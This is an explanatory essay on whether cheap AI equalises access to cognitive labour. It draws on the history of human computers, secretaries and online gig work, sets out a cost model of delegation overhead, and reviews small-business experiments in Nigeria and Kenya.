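# Cheap, on-demand intelligence: does AI equalise access to cognitive labour?

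## What it would mean for AI to equalise access

Cognitive labour is work done mainly by thinking, such as writing, analysing, advising, translating, coding or organising. People with money have long bought it from secretaries, tutors and lawyers, while most others did the thinking themselves or went without. Since the early 2020s, AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have supplied more and more of this work at any hour and at a low price. Many people in the AI industry therefore expect AI to equalise access by giving everybody the help that only the well-off used to have. People dispute this partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use "equalise" for several different outcomes.

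### Two claims about cheap intelligence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the case for AI as an equaliser at a conference held by the investment firm BlackRock in March 2026 (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He described intelligence as "a utility like electricity or water" that people will buy from OpenAI "on a meter". He wants everybody to have "access to geniuses, as many as they need", and intelligence to become "too cheap to meter". In support, he estimated that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in roughly 16 months, between OpenAI's first reasoning model and its latest model at the time.

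If intelligence were "too cheap to meter", nobody's budget would limit how much they used. If it is metered like electricity, everyone may face the same price per unit, but richer people can still buy more. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* mocked the metered version by imagining someone who cannot pay their intelligence bill. Altman himself expects some customers to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and someday billions, on a single problem.

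His promise depends on there being enough computing power. If there isn't, he said, the price gets very high and intelligence "kind of goes to rich people". Fortune (2024) quoted a blog post from that year in which he gave the same warning, that without enough infrastructure AI becomes "mostly a tool for rich people". The warning may be true, but it is also an argument for building what OpenAI wants, since the company needs an enormous number of data centres.

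Microsoft has a similar slogan, "intelligence on tap". It argues in an essay on the subject that for most of human history, if you needed intelligence to solve a problem, "you had to hire a person", but now a company can draw on it like electricity. In this account, "any leader or employee" of a business that buys the software gains access. That could flatten the hierarchy inside the business, but it doesn't help people whose employer doesn't buy the software, or who have no employer.

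The opposing claim is that cheap intelligence is not new, because human labour has supplied it for generations. Artificial general intelligence usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts the world's population, then about 7.7 billion, as general intelligences already in operation, most of them available for less than $2 an hour. It argues that if extra minds were so valuable, hundreds of millions of people with perfectly good brains would not be out of work. One commenter replied that artificial minds could be faster, cheaper and better at working together than human ones, and so could change the world without being any smarter. Altman's estimate of a thousandfold price fall in 16 months favours the commenter, because no wage has ever fallen that fast.

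*Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, Gwern's essay about the AI models of 2024, proposes a test for anyone who finds AI useless for some task: "could you outsource it to a human being who worked for free?" Often the answer is no, because explaining the task and checking the result would take longer than doing it. Gwern thinks this is why even famous and very busy people never handed over most of what they did. If so, making AI cheaper can't fix the problem. The rich already had access to other people's minds and got limited use out of it, so the same access might not do much for everybody else. Microsoft's essay takes nearly the opposite view and counts freedom from onboarding and training costs among the advantages of intelligence on tap.

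The "old news" claim is incomplete as an argument about equality because it overlooks the income gap between buyer and seller. Labour at two dollars an hour is cheap for someone who earns fifty, but someone who earns two gains nothing by hiring another person at that rate, unless that person is better at the task. The human market for cheap thinking relied on buyers earning more than sellers. AI sold to everyone at the same price does not rely on that gap, so it could reach people who took part in the older market only as workers.

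### On-demand help, automation and augmentation

An on-demand service is one that users can start when they need it and stop five minutes later, without hiring anyone or making an appointment. Chatbots are on-demand services that mostly answer questions, while AI agents carry out tasks with many steps. If someone gets a parking fine, a chatbot explains how to appeal, whereas an agent collects the documents, writes the appeal and files it. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, describes the move from chatbots to agents as one from "asking" to "doing". She also predicts that individuals and small businesses will gain capabilities that only much larger organisations used to have.

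Economists distinguish automation, where AI does a task instead of a person, from augmentation, where AI helps a person do it. The labour economist David Autor (2024) gives examples of both from older technology in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. London cab drivers train for years to memorise the city's streets, and navigation apps automated that expertise, making it economically unnecessary. Radar, GPS and two-way radio instead augmented air traffic controllers, who could do little more than watch the sky without them.

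The same tool can automate some people's work while augmenting other people's. The app that automated the cabbie's expertise also augmented newcomers who could drive but didn't know London. Augmentation also doesn't have to come before automation. Gwern suspects that AI may be of little use to a given white-collar worker until it can replace that worker, which would benefit only whoever employs the AI.

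### Three gaps that can move in opposite directions

"Equaliser" runs together three gaps between people:

- The access gap is the difference in whether they can get a cognitive service of a given quality at all.
- The performance gap is the difference in how well they do the same task.
- The income gap is the difference in what they earn or own.

The words "of a given quality" matter in the first of these. A free chatbot doesn't provide the same service as a lawyer who reads the whole file and answers for mistakes, so giving everyone the chatbot closes the gap only for help a chatbot can give. Price also isn't the only barrier. The writer Venkatesh Rao points out in *Commodity Intelligence* that not everyone can get a commodity. Gold is a commodity, but most people own little or none. Textbooks on classical mechanics are plentiful, but only a small fraction of humanity has the aptitude and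 schooling to make full use of them.

A tenant who faces eviction and cannot afford a lawyer could use a free AI legal assistant to explain the notice, find the deadline and draft a reply. If the draft is as good as a law firm's, the access gap between this tenant and a richer one has closed. The income gap would still widen between a paralegal who loses hours and pay because the assistant now drafts such replies and a shareholder who gets richer from owning part of the company behind it. The performance gap between tenants could narrow or widen. A tenant who writes badly may now produce a letter as good as anyone's, or one who was already organised may give the assistant better documents and pull further ahead.

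The income gap can also narrow while the access gap grows. A government could tax AI profits and pay every citizen a dividend, while the most capable models stayed with a few approved companies.

Something like the tenant's case has already happened on a large scale. Autor recalls that in 2005 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, marvelled that a 14-year-old in Romania or Bangalore now had all the information and software needed to apply knowledge freely. Access to information did spread, but Autor argues that information is only an input to decisions, and that easier access to it made the people who take the important decisions more valuable. Computers also automated much of the clerical and production work in the middle of the pay scale. In Autor's account, computerisation contributed to four decades of rising inequality.

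OpenAI now draws this distinction itself. In August 2025 it proposed a "Right to AI" in a Semafor opinion piece, *To get AI right, it should be a right*, with access at the centre, "from which other rights will flow". A year later, in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it reported a billion ChatGPT users and called broad access "only part of the equation", the rest being how societies deploy AI and distribute its benefits. Altman went further in his BlackRock talk, where he promised geniuses for everybody but also predicted trouble for people who live on wages. He said that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between workers and owners, and that this changes if people in many current jobs can't outwork a GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He doubted that anyone knows what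 to do about it.

### Ratios and differences

Even for a single gap, whether AI narrows it can depend on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose AI raises the income of a household on $20,000 by $1,000 and that of a household on $500,000 by $10,000. The ratio of their incomes falls from 25 to about 24.3, but the difference grows from $480,000 to $489,000.

| | Before | After | Change |
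|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer household | $20,000 | $21,000 | +5% |
| Richer household | $500,000 | $510,000 | +2% |
| Ratio of incomes | 25.0 | 24.3 | narrower |
| Difference in incomes | $480,000 | $489,000 | wider |

The poorer household's percentage gain was two and a half times the richer one's, but ten of every eleven new dollars went to the richer household. An optimist who cites the first figure and a pessimist who cites the second are both right.

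The difference narrows only if the richer household gains fewer dollars than the poorer one, which here means less than $1,000. The ratio narrows whenever the richer household gains less than 25 times as much as the poorer one, which here means less than $25,000. The two measures therefore disagree whenever the richer household gains between $1,000 and $25,000. That range widens the further apart two households start, so the disagreement is worst for the comparisons people care about most.

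Performance gaps can also narrow by one measure and widen by another. If a novice goes from two finished tasks an hour to three, and an expert from six to eight, the novice has gained 50 percent and the expert 33 percent, but the expert's lead has grown from four tasks an hour to five. Testing for "levelling", meaning a change that helps those who start behind more than those who start ahead, therefore requires stating which gap is meant and how it is measured.

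The better measure depends on what the money is for. When people bid for something in fixed supply, such as houses in one city, relative incomes matter most, because a rise in everyone's income mostly pushes up the price. When the price per unit is set, as it would be on Altman's meter, the difference in dollars shows how much more one household can buy than the other. In the example, the gap between what the richer and poorer households can buy has grown by $9,000 worth of machine thinking.

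Income also doesn't measure everything people gain from AI. The tenant with the free legal assistant is better off, though their income hasn't changed. Economists call this kind of benefit consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would have paid minus what they did pay. Lichtenberg reports that Altman expects prices could fall so far that GDP, the standard measure of a country's output, might plummet even in a time of abundance. If he is right, income figures alone will be a poor guide to who has gained from AI.

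### What economists expect

Autor hopes AI can reverse what computers did. Computers made rule-based tasks cheap but left judgement to elite professionals. AI can support judgement, so it could let more workers do part of what doctors, lawyers and software engineers now do. He calls this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable", and it applies to workers who already have relevant training, much as a pneumatic nail gun saves a roofer time but endangers a home hobbyist.

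Autor himself points out a problem with this hope, which is that expertise earns a premium only while it is scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, because few people can do the first job and most can do the second. If an expertise spreads widely enough, its price falls. In the extreme case, Autor writes, everyone is an expert, so no one's expertise is scarce, and most of the wealth goes to the owners of AI patents.

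Daron Acemoglu, who like Autor is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects less from AI. He expects modest productivity gains over about a decade, shared unequally, with owners of capital likely to do better than workers.

In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) argue that whether AI narrows the gap between workers depends on whether they differ mainly in prediction or in judgement. Prediction is working out how likely each outcome is, and judgement is deciding how much each outcome matters. A doctor predicts when estimating the chance that a lump is cancerous, and uses judgement when weighing that chance against the harm of an operation. Because AI supplies prediction, it improves the work of people who are weaker at it and narrows the gap, as a study of call-centre staff suggests. When workers differ in judgement, the gap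 widens because the better ones get more out of the machine's suggestions, as happened among university debaters. The economists think the first effect could raise call-centre wages in India relative to the United States, while the second draws high-value work towards places like American innovation hubs.

Their forecast assumes that judgement will stay scarce, but it may not. Altman told the BlackRock audience that when he has an idea for a new strategy or product, he asks OpenAI's tools about it before he tries it on a colleague. He still wants a person to take responsibility for the decision. But if AI becomes good at weighing outcomes as well as predicting them, people with good judgement will lose some of the advantage that Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to magnify.

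## Cheap cognitive labour before AI: what it cost and who bought it

Cheap cognitive labour was for sale long before chatbots existed. Governments, observatories and offices bought routine thinking in bulk, and for about two decades people have been able to hire strangers online for a few dollars an hour. There were far fewer buyers than such low prices would suggest, partly because the help was cheap only for people who earned much more than the helper.

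### Human computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living. In the 1790s the French government had the engineer Gaspard de Prony produce a set of mathematical tables. According to a letter the English mathematician Charles Babbage wrote to promote his own calculating engine, five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight skilled calculators used them to work out starting numbers. Then 60 to 80 people, few of whom knew more than basic arithmetic, did the additions and subtractions, and the results filled seventeen large volumes.

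Babbage's *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) explains why this saved money. An employer who splits up a job by difficulty can pay for only as much skill as each step needs. A man who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles shouldn't spend his time turning a wheel when someone else will do it for sixpence, a sixteenth of his wage or less, and a mathematician shouldn't do sums for the same reason. But Babbage added that dividing labour takes a lot of capital and pays only where there is great demand for the product. It therefore suited a state that had the capital and wanted millions of figures, but not a merchant who had little capital and only one hard sum to do.

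The Harvard College Observatory bought the same kind of labour a century later. More than 80 women worked there under its director, Edward Pickering, mostly studying and cataloguing photographs of the night sky. In 1900 most of them earned 25 cents an hour, and Williamina Fleming, the curator of the photographs, earned about 50. *Harvard College Observatory*, a history guide from the American Institute of Physics, puts Fleming's rate at about $19 in today's money, which makes the ordinary rate about $9.50. It also reports that male assistants earned nearly five times as much, while Smithsonian Magazine's *The Women Who Mapped the Universe and Still Couldn't Get Any Respect* says a man would have earned double. The two figures may refer to different groups of men.

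Pickering recommended "unskilled and therefore inexpensive labor" under careful supervision, but Fleming was skilled. She discovered a series of spectral lines now named after Pickering. When she asked him about her pay, he told her it was excellent as women's salaries went. He could pay her little because other employers also paid women badly.

The US government's Mathematical Tables Project, which ran in New York from 1938, hired people who couldn't find other work to be human computers. At its height it had about 450. According to NIST's *Prehistory*, an account by the US standards agency, most of them only added, fewer subtracted, and just one or two did division. They didn't understand negative numbers, so they worked with black and red pencils, and a sign on the wall said to hand any sum that mixed the colours to another group. They filled 37 volumes of tables and later worked on ballistics,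 air navigation and the atomic bomb. Grier's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* describes a scientist who wanted the government to spend the money on fellowships instead, and who guessed that it would support up to 30 mathematics students, or one for every 15 computers.

The people who directed these calculations worked for governments or research institutions. The finished tables reached more people, because an engineer could buy the results of thousands of hours of arithmetic for the price of a book. But the tables covered only the calculations their makers had expected people to need, and nobody could ask the project for help with a calculation of their own, such as a household budget.

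### Clerks and secretaries

Ordinary businesses began to buy cognitive labour on a large scale in the late nineteenth century. Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers* puts the number of clerical workers in the United States at 74,000 in 1870 and 3.7 million in 1930. Women's share of these jobs rose from 2.5 percent to 53 percent. Macmillan's *White-Collar Workers* explains that educated men had many other careers to choose from, while secretarial work was one of the few ways middle-class white women could earn money from their literacy. Sylvie Thygeson, who taught at a country school in Illinois in the 1880s, learned typing and stenography because teaching didn't pay a living wage.

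By 1980, 3.8 million women worked as secretaries in the United States, according to Labor Department figures in the Women's Bureau's *100 Years of Working Women*. That was about one in twelve women in the labour force. Most people who had a secretary relied on their employer to pay for one, and they lost the help when they left the job.

Some wealthy people had help on demand because they paid a private secretary to be available. The writer Lucienne Boyce has collected accounts of such posts in early twentieth-century Britain. One secretary lived in her employer's house and received his correspondence at nine in the evening. Another helped to run a lady's estate and village library, and kept records of which pensioners were entitled to coal and meat. She might get typing at 5.30 that had to be ready by 7.30, and said she never knew when her employer would call on her.

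### Online and offshore work

The internet let people sell thinking in much smaller pieces. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, people post tasks such as transcribing audio or tagging images, and workers do them for a fixed payment each. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams et al., 2017) used a browser plugin to log 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The LessWrong post's estimate of under $2 an hour for most human intelligence was therefore close for this market. The women at Harvard had earned several times as much as the median Mechanical Turk worker in real terms.

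One reason for the low earnings is that requesters pay only for finished tasks. When Hara and colleagues counted only the time when a worker had a task open, the median spell of work paid $3.18 an hour. When they also counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks, it paid $1.77. Workers also lost time on tasks they gave up or requesters rejected. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more of the work. The workers studied had chosen to install a plugin that showed them hourly rates, so they may not be typical, though people who watch their hourly pay probably earn more than average.

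Requesters usually posted tasks in groups. The plugin, which recorded only its own users' activity, found an average of about 36 tasks per group. Group posting suits a company with 10,000 photographs to label, but someone who wants help with one difficult letter has much the same problem as Babbage's merchant.

AI companies have become important buyers of this kind of work because they need people to label training data. *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines* (Banerjee and Hamza, 2026) cites industry estimates that about 70,000 people in India did such labelling in 2021, in a market worth about $250 million, with much of the demand from the United States. If both figures cover the same workforce, that is about $3,600 of revenue per worker per year, which has to cover the labelling firms' other costs and profits as well as wages.

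Online freelancers sell larger jobs, such as building a website, translating a manual or doing clerical work remotely as a "virtual assistant". The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023) estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work, which includes both freelancing and the small tasks sold on sites like Mechanical Turk. The lower number is an estimate of registered workers, based on data from the platforms' websites. The higher one comes from a survey in 17 countries and includes people who do very little of this work. *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (Casilli, 2023) questions the higher estimate. Just over half of the workers surveyed put in less than ten hours a week, so even if that estimate is right, it represents fewer than 435 million full-time jobs.

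The buyers are mostly in rich countries. On the largest English-language platforms in 2022, 77 percent of the jobs came from high-income countries, including 37 percent from the United States, and 0.4 percent came from low-income countries. More than half of the workers on the platforms covered by the same index were in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan. The Philippines, well known as a source of remote assistants, posted 1 percent of the jobs. These figures exclude most of the Chinese market. Demand is slowly shifting away from the United States, whose share fell by ten percentage points between 2017 and 2022, while India's rose to 8 percent.

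Software and technology made up about a third of the jobs posted in 2022. Clerical work and data entry, the closest thing to the old secretarial pool, made up 23 percent, up from 15 percent five years earlier.

### Why cheap help needs a pay gap

Large companies have long sent office work abroad, but very few individuals could do the same. *Commodifying Thinking*, an essay on LessWrong, retells the story of Bob, an American programmer who paid a Chinese consultancy to do his job and became his firm's best programmer. The essay calls this about the closest thing to outsourced thinking before AI. Governments and firms were already buying more routine thinking than that implies, but the essay is right that Bob was unusual, because his arrangement depended on earning an American salary and paying Chinese rates.

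We can measure how cheap help is for a particular buyer by how many minutes they must work to pay for an hour of it. This is the price of an hour of help divided by the buyer's hourly pay, multiplied by 60. If help costs $6 an hour, someone who earns $40 an hour must work 9 minutes to pay for an hour of it, while someone who earns $6 an hour must work the full hour.

| Buyer's hourly pay | Minutes of work to buy an hour of help at $2 | At $6 | At $15 |
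|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 9 |
| $40 | 3 | 9 | 22.5 |
| $15 | 8 | 24 | 60 |
| $6 | 20 | 60 | 150 |
| $2 | 60 | 180 | 450 |

Six dollars an hour is a realistic price for online freelance work. Freelancers in Bangladesh told World Bank researchers that they earned an average of $967 a month from online platforms, or about $6 an hour for full-time work. That was high pay locally, where the average household income was only about $150 a month in 2016. An hour's work can be cheap for the buyer and well paid for the seller if wages are very different where they live.

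The table leaves out tax. People pay for private help from after-tax income, so at a tax rate of 25 percent the 9 minutes become 12. A business can usually deduct the cost of help from its taxable profit, which is another reason firms buy more of it than households do.

Skilled help can be worth buying even when the buyer earns no more than the worker. If a translation would take the buyer ten hours and a translator one, and both earn the same hourly rate, the buyer can pay for it with one hour's earnings and save nine hours. That's why people on ordinary incomes sometimes pay an accountant. But secretaries and assistants mostly do work that the buyer could do just as well, so hiring them makes financial sense only if the buyer earns more than they do.

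The size of the population also limits how many people can have a full-time human assistant, whatever the price. At most half of all adults could have one, because the other half would have to work as the assistants.

### Inequality and hired help

If cheap help depends on a pay gap, people should hire more of it where incomes are more unequal. Sociologists have tested this on paid domestic work (cleaning, childcare and eldercare in private homes). This work isn't mainly cognitive, but the same reasoning about pay gaps applies, and households often pay for it themselves.

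Ruth Milkman, Ellen Reese and Benita Roth argued in 1998 that class inequality was a key reason for the growth of domestic work in the United States. Milkman's *How exceptional is the USA?* (2025) restates the argument that, other things being equal, a wider gap between rich and poor makes it easier for richer households to afford help. As American incomes became more equal between the 1930s and the mid-1970s, domestic workers' share of the labour force fell so sharply that some commentators thought the occupation was dying out. Inequality then grew again, and between 1980 and 2012 domestic workers' share of female employment doubled.

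Milkman also cites a 2015 study of 74 countries by Merita Jokela, who found that, of the factors she examined, income inequality best predicted how common domestic work was. The share of migrants in the population mattered less, and the share of old people made no significant difference once she controlled for other factors.

A writer on the blog Crooked Timber (2023) describes an academic in Mexico who paid his full-time maid about 20 percent of his take-home pay. If they worked similar hours, he earned her hourly wage in about 12 minutes. His income fell just short of the country's top 1 percent, and hers was still higher than that of nearly 90 percent of Mexican workers. The writer, who was trying to fit an academic life in Britain around childcare, cooking and driving to ballet lessons, could not afford similar help.

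These are correlations, and inequality may not be the whole cause. Milkman also gives weight to the lack of public childcare and eldercare in the United States, which pushes families to buy their own. Inequality gives rich households more to spend and also leaves poor workers with fewer alternatives. Evidence from subsidies also links the use of home help to wealth. Several European governments have paid part of its cost, and the main beneficiaries have been wealthier households, many of which would have hired someone anyway.

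How affordable cleaners are depends largely on inequality within a country, because cleaners have to live near the homes they clean. Online workers can live anywhere, so a buyer in a fairly equal country like Denmark can take advantage of the much larger pay gap between Denmark and Bangladesh.

### What else kept buyers few

By this arithmetic, most workers in rich countries could have afforded a few hours of online help a week. Yet Upwork, one of the largest freelancing platforms, told World Bank researchers that small companies hiring people for small tasks made up the vast majority of its transactions. Something other than the hourly rate kept ordinary households from hiring.

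One obstacle was that cognitive labour was hard to buy in small amounts. Before the internet, an employer who wanted a secretary generally had to hire one for regular hours and have enough work to fill them. A large company could keep a designer busy all year, but a small one that needed a single logo might have gone without. Online platforms removed much of this problem for small firms. Datta and Chen found that 34 percent of the firms with fewer than five employees in their survey hired online workers at least weekly, twice the proportion among larger firms. The survey covered only 364 firms, all sought out because they hire online, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. Still, it suggests that online work narrowed an access gap between small and large businesses.

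Sixty percent of these firms said they first hired online because they needed a skill they didn't have, and fewer than a quarter because it was cheaper than doing the work in-house. Households rarely need a logo or a database, and are more likely to need someone to handle their bills, forms and appointments. That work takes little specialised skill, but it means giving a stranger access to private accounts.

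Trust matters more to small buyers than to large ones. When choosing a platform, 46 percent of the smallest firms put trust first, compared with 34 percent of larger firms, and the smallest firms also cared more about how platforms settle disputes. A family that loses $200 on a bad freelancer might not try again, while a company can write off the loss. Language was also a barrier. A third of online workers said English was one of their main difficulties on global platforms, and buyers who speak only Hungarian or Thai have far fewer people to choose from.

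Licensing kept households from hiring cheap foreign professionals for some of the help they need most. A lawyer in another country usually can't represent a tenant in a local court, and a foreign doctor can't prescribe medicine. Professional services, a category that includes legal advice, made up only 3 percent of the jobs on the main platforms in 2022. Licensing is probably part of the reason, although people may also prefer to meet their lawyer in person.

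Finding and hiring someone also took time. NASA needed nine months to a year to buy services through its normal procedures. It cut this to three or four weeks by approving 32 online platforms in advance, which gave it access to up to 120 million freelancers. NASA could spread that effort over hundreds of projects, but a person who wants two hours of help has to write the advert, compare the applicants and arrange the payment for those two hours alone, and then still has to explain the task.

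NASA, the Harvard Observatory, companies with offshore offices and rich people with private secretaries all had cheap intelligence on demand before AI. Small firms got a useful amount of it once the platforms arrived. Most households in rich countries could afford the hourly rate, but the services suited businesses better.

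## Why cheap help often goes unused: the work of delegating

A buyer who hires a helper still has to explain the task, check the result and bear the consequences of any mistake the check misses. Together these are the delegation overhead. Most of it is the buyer's own time, so a lower price does little to reduce it. This overhead is probably one reason households that could afford an online assistant for a few dollars an hour seldom hired one. If AI doesn't reduce the overhead, people may gain much less from nearly free intelligence than they would expect from its price.

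### A helper who works for free

In the full version of Gwern's test, someone would do your task for free, but they have amnesia and communicate only by email, which is roughly what using a chatbot was like in 2024. If a human helper like this wouldn't save you time, the reason can't be that machines are less able than people. So people may delegate very little even to a very capable AI.

One test Gwern suggests is to email yourself a request and answer it as a stranger would, using only what the email contains. A more expensive one is to set aside $1,000 a month for a human assistant, treat the money as already spent, and see which tasks are worth delegating. He expects most people to find few. Some remote-assistant agencies make new clients fill out forms and take a short course on how to use an assistant.

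People who have managed staff have already practised delegating. Gwern, who grew up middle-class, describes struggling to think of anything to ask the staff for at luxury hotels. If handing work to AI takes similar practice, executives start with an advantage unrelated to price.

Gwern argues that good tasks are scarce because people and firms have arranged everything around not having such help. A company that needed a clerk to read a million pages a day would have gone bankrupt before any machine could do the job, so the companies that survived need the kinds of work that people can do. They may have to reorganise before AI is worth much to them, and some of their staff will resist. An employee whose career depends on nobody reading certain data will obstruct an AI analyst as readily as a human one. Gwern calls this "automation as colonization wave", because new organisations may have to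 displace the old ones, which can take decades.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in American manufacturing. Using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, they estimate that industrial AI made firms less productive and less profitable at first, and that the gains came later. Older businesses suffered most of the early losses. Industrial AI differs from a chatbot, but these firms also had to change how they worked before they benefited from it.

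Gwern's own example is a short essay on why cats suddenly bite people who are stroking them. He wrote it in an hour or two and valued it at about $100. Several chatbots commented on it, but he valued their contribution at under $5. He thought the models of 2024 could probably have written the whole essay if they had been able to search his notes, imitate his style and edit his website's files. He would have paid $100 for each such essay and had about ten such ideas a month, so his spending on AI could have risen from $50 to $1,000 a month without the models becoming any more intelligent.

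Those limits have now largely gone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of one of the leading models of late 2026, describes an agent that fills in online forms, organises calendars, updates customer records and writes documents in the user's own style. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that the best models are almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. But Gwern's argument was mainly about the buyer, who still has to give instructions to a more capable helper.

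### When delegating pays

Handing over a task makes sense if the time it would have taken is worth more than everything that delegating costs:

v·T > p·h + v·(e + c) + L

- v is the value of an hour of the buyer's time, and T is how many hours the buyer would need to do the task.
- p is the helper's hourly price, and h is how many hours the helper needs.
- e and c are the hours the buyer spends explaining the task and checking the result.
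- L is the expected loss from errors, meaning what they would cost multiplied by how likely they are.

Suppose a buyer would need three hours to sort a year's receipts, and a helper who charges $6 an hour would need four. Explaining the job takes the buyer an hour, checking it takes half an hour, and the expected loss from errors is $10. If the buyer's time is worth $40 an hour, doing the job alone costs $120. Delegating it costs $94, including $24 for the helper, $60 of the buyer's time and $10 for errors. The buyer gains $26 by delegating, or $50 if the help is free.

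For someone whose time is worth $6 an hour, doing the job alone costs $18 and delegating it costs $43. Delegating leaves them $25 worse off, and they would still be $1 worse off if the help were free.

Making the help free saves each buyer $24, which is 36 minutes' earnings for the richer buyer and four hours' earnings for the poorer one. The price cut by itself therefore favours the poorer buyer. Delegating still isn't worthwhile for that buyer, because the hour and a half it saves is worth $9 to them and errors cost $10. The richer buyer also loses $10 to errors, but saves time worth $60.

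Moving the buyer's time to one side of the condition makes this easier to see:

v·(T − e − c) > p·h + L

The bracketed term is the time the buyer saves. If explaining and checking take as long as the task, this is zero and no price is low enough to make delegating worthwhile, which is the case Gwern has in mind. Otherwise, delegating is worthwhile once the value of the buyer's time exceeds the right-hand side divided by the hours saved. In the example, that threshold is about $22.67 an hour when help costs $6 an hour and about $6.67 when it is free.

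| Value of the buyer's hour | Gain with help at $6 an hour | Gain with free help | Gain with free help and half the explaining and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $116 | $140 | $215 |
| $40 | $26 | $50 | $80 |
| $15 | −$11.50 | $12.50 | $23.75 |
| $6 | −$25 | −$1 | $3.50 |

Free help makes delegating worthwhile for the person on $15, and a lower overhead makes it worthwhile for the person on $6. Both changes let more people benefit, which narrows the access gap. But halving the overhead is worth $75 to the person on $100 and only $4.50 to the person on $6, so the difference between their gains grows.

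The value of someone's time can differ from their wage. A salaried worker who saves an hour usually can't sell it, and a single parent on a low wage might pay a lot for a free evening.

Delegating is also more worthwhile when jobs repeat. If the low earner has ten similar jobs and explains them only once, explaining takes an average of six minutes per job instead of an hour. With free help, a loss of $1 per job becomes a gain of $4.40. This favours businesses, which repeat tasks more often than households do. The helper must also remember the instructions, which Gwern's amnesiac could not do.

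### Tasks the buyer cannot do

The condition assumes that the buyer could do the task alone. Someone who can't do it saves no time by delegating, but gets a result they would otherwise have gone without. The value of that result, V, therefore replaces v·T:

V > p·h + v·(e + c) + L

Suppose a former employer owes a worker $200, and the worker doesn't know how to write a formal claim. A professional who charged $100 an hour for four hours would cost twice what the claim is worth. If free help can write it and the other numbers stay the same, a worker whose time is worth $6 an hour gains $181. A worker whose time is worth $40 an hour gains $130, because the time they spend explaining and checking is worth more. The lower earner gains more in dollars and far more as a share of income.

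Cheap help may therefore matter most to people who would otherwise have none. Most firms in the World Bank's survey first hired online to get a skill they lacked.

Checking is the weak point, because a worker who can't write a legal claim may not be able to recognise a bad one either. Half an hour of reading might then catch no errors, which raises the expected loss. In this example, free help remains worthwhile for the low earner until that loss reaches $191. It is unlikely to get that high if the worst outcome is losing a $200 claim, but it easily could if a bad letter might make the worker liable for the employer's legal costs.

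### Specialists in Nigeria and a chatbot in Kenya

In *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*, Anderson and McKenzie (2022) tested whether small firms do better when owners learn a skill or when someone else supplies it. They randomly assigned 753 Nigerian firms with 2 to 15 workers to a control group or to one of four kinds of help. VoxDev's *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success* (2021) gives the costs and the results over two years.

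| Kind of help | What the firm received | Approximate cost per firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 25 hours online and 12 days in person | $2,000 | No clear change in business practices |
| Consulting | 88 hours of personal advice over six to nine months | $4,000 | Business growth |
| Insourcing | A subsidy to recruit and employ a full-time specialist | $2,000 | Better marketing, but an unclear effect on profit |
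| Outsourcing | A subsidy for an outside specialist, usually one day a week | $2,000 | Better marketing and about $100 more profit a month |

Outsourcing raised the firms' profits by roughly a tenth, from about $1,000 a month. Most firms that could choose a specialist chose one in marketing, who helped them find new products and sell through social media. The subsidies shrank over eight or nine months, and the firms kept at least a third of the specialists after the subsidies ended. The extra profit from outsourcing covered the cost of the subsidy in just over a year.

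The help was worth buying, yet few firms had bought it. When Anderson and McKenzie asked owners why, about half gave reasons to do with information, such as not knowing any providers or not being able to judge them. To address this, they built an online marketplace for a second experiment, reported in *What prevents more small firms from purchasing professional business services?* (2021). They showed it to 757 of 1,054 small firms, most of which also saw star ratings based on visits by mystery shoppers. The ratings led owners to prefer better providers. But six months later, the firms shown the marketplace were no more likely to have hired a provider than the 297 that hadn't seen it. Only 7 percent of firms had used a human resources provider, and about 3 percent a marketing or accounting one.

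The follow-up survey took place as the Covid-19 pandemic began, which probably contributed to the low uptake. But Anderson and McKenzie suspect the deeper problem is that many owners don't know their firm is badly run, or what a specialist could do about it, until they have worked with one. Gwern similarly thinks people struggle to find uses for help they have never had. Anderson and McKenzie suggest discounts and free trials as a remedy. A free chatbot has an advantage here, since trying it takes an owner only a few minutes.

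*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that gave business owners in Kenya free advice from AI. The researchers recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023 and gave about half of them unlimited use of a WhatsApp assistant running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The other half received written business guides, which almost none of them seem to have used. The businesses were much smaller than the Nigerian ones, and nine in ten made between about $15 and $340 a month. The assistant cost a few dollars per person, compared with hundreds for most training programmes.

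On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners who started with below-median performance did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, while those who started above the median may have done over 15 percent better. The evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gains. Either way, the gap between the two groups grew. In experiments where people use AI for one well-defined task, by contrast, weaker performers often gain most.

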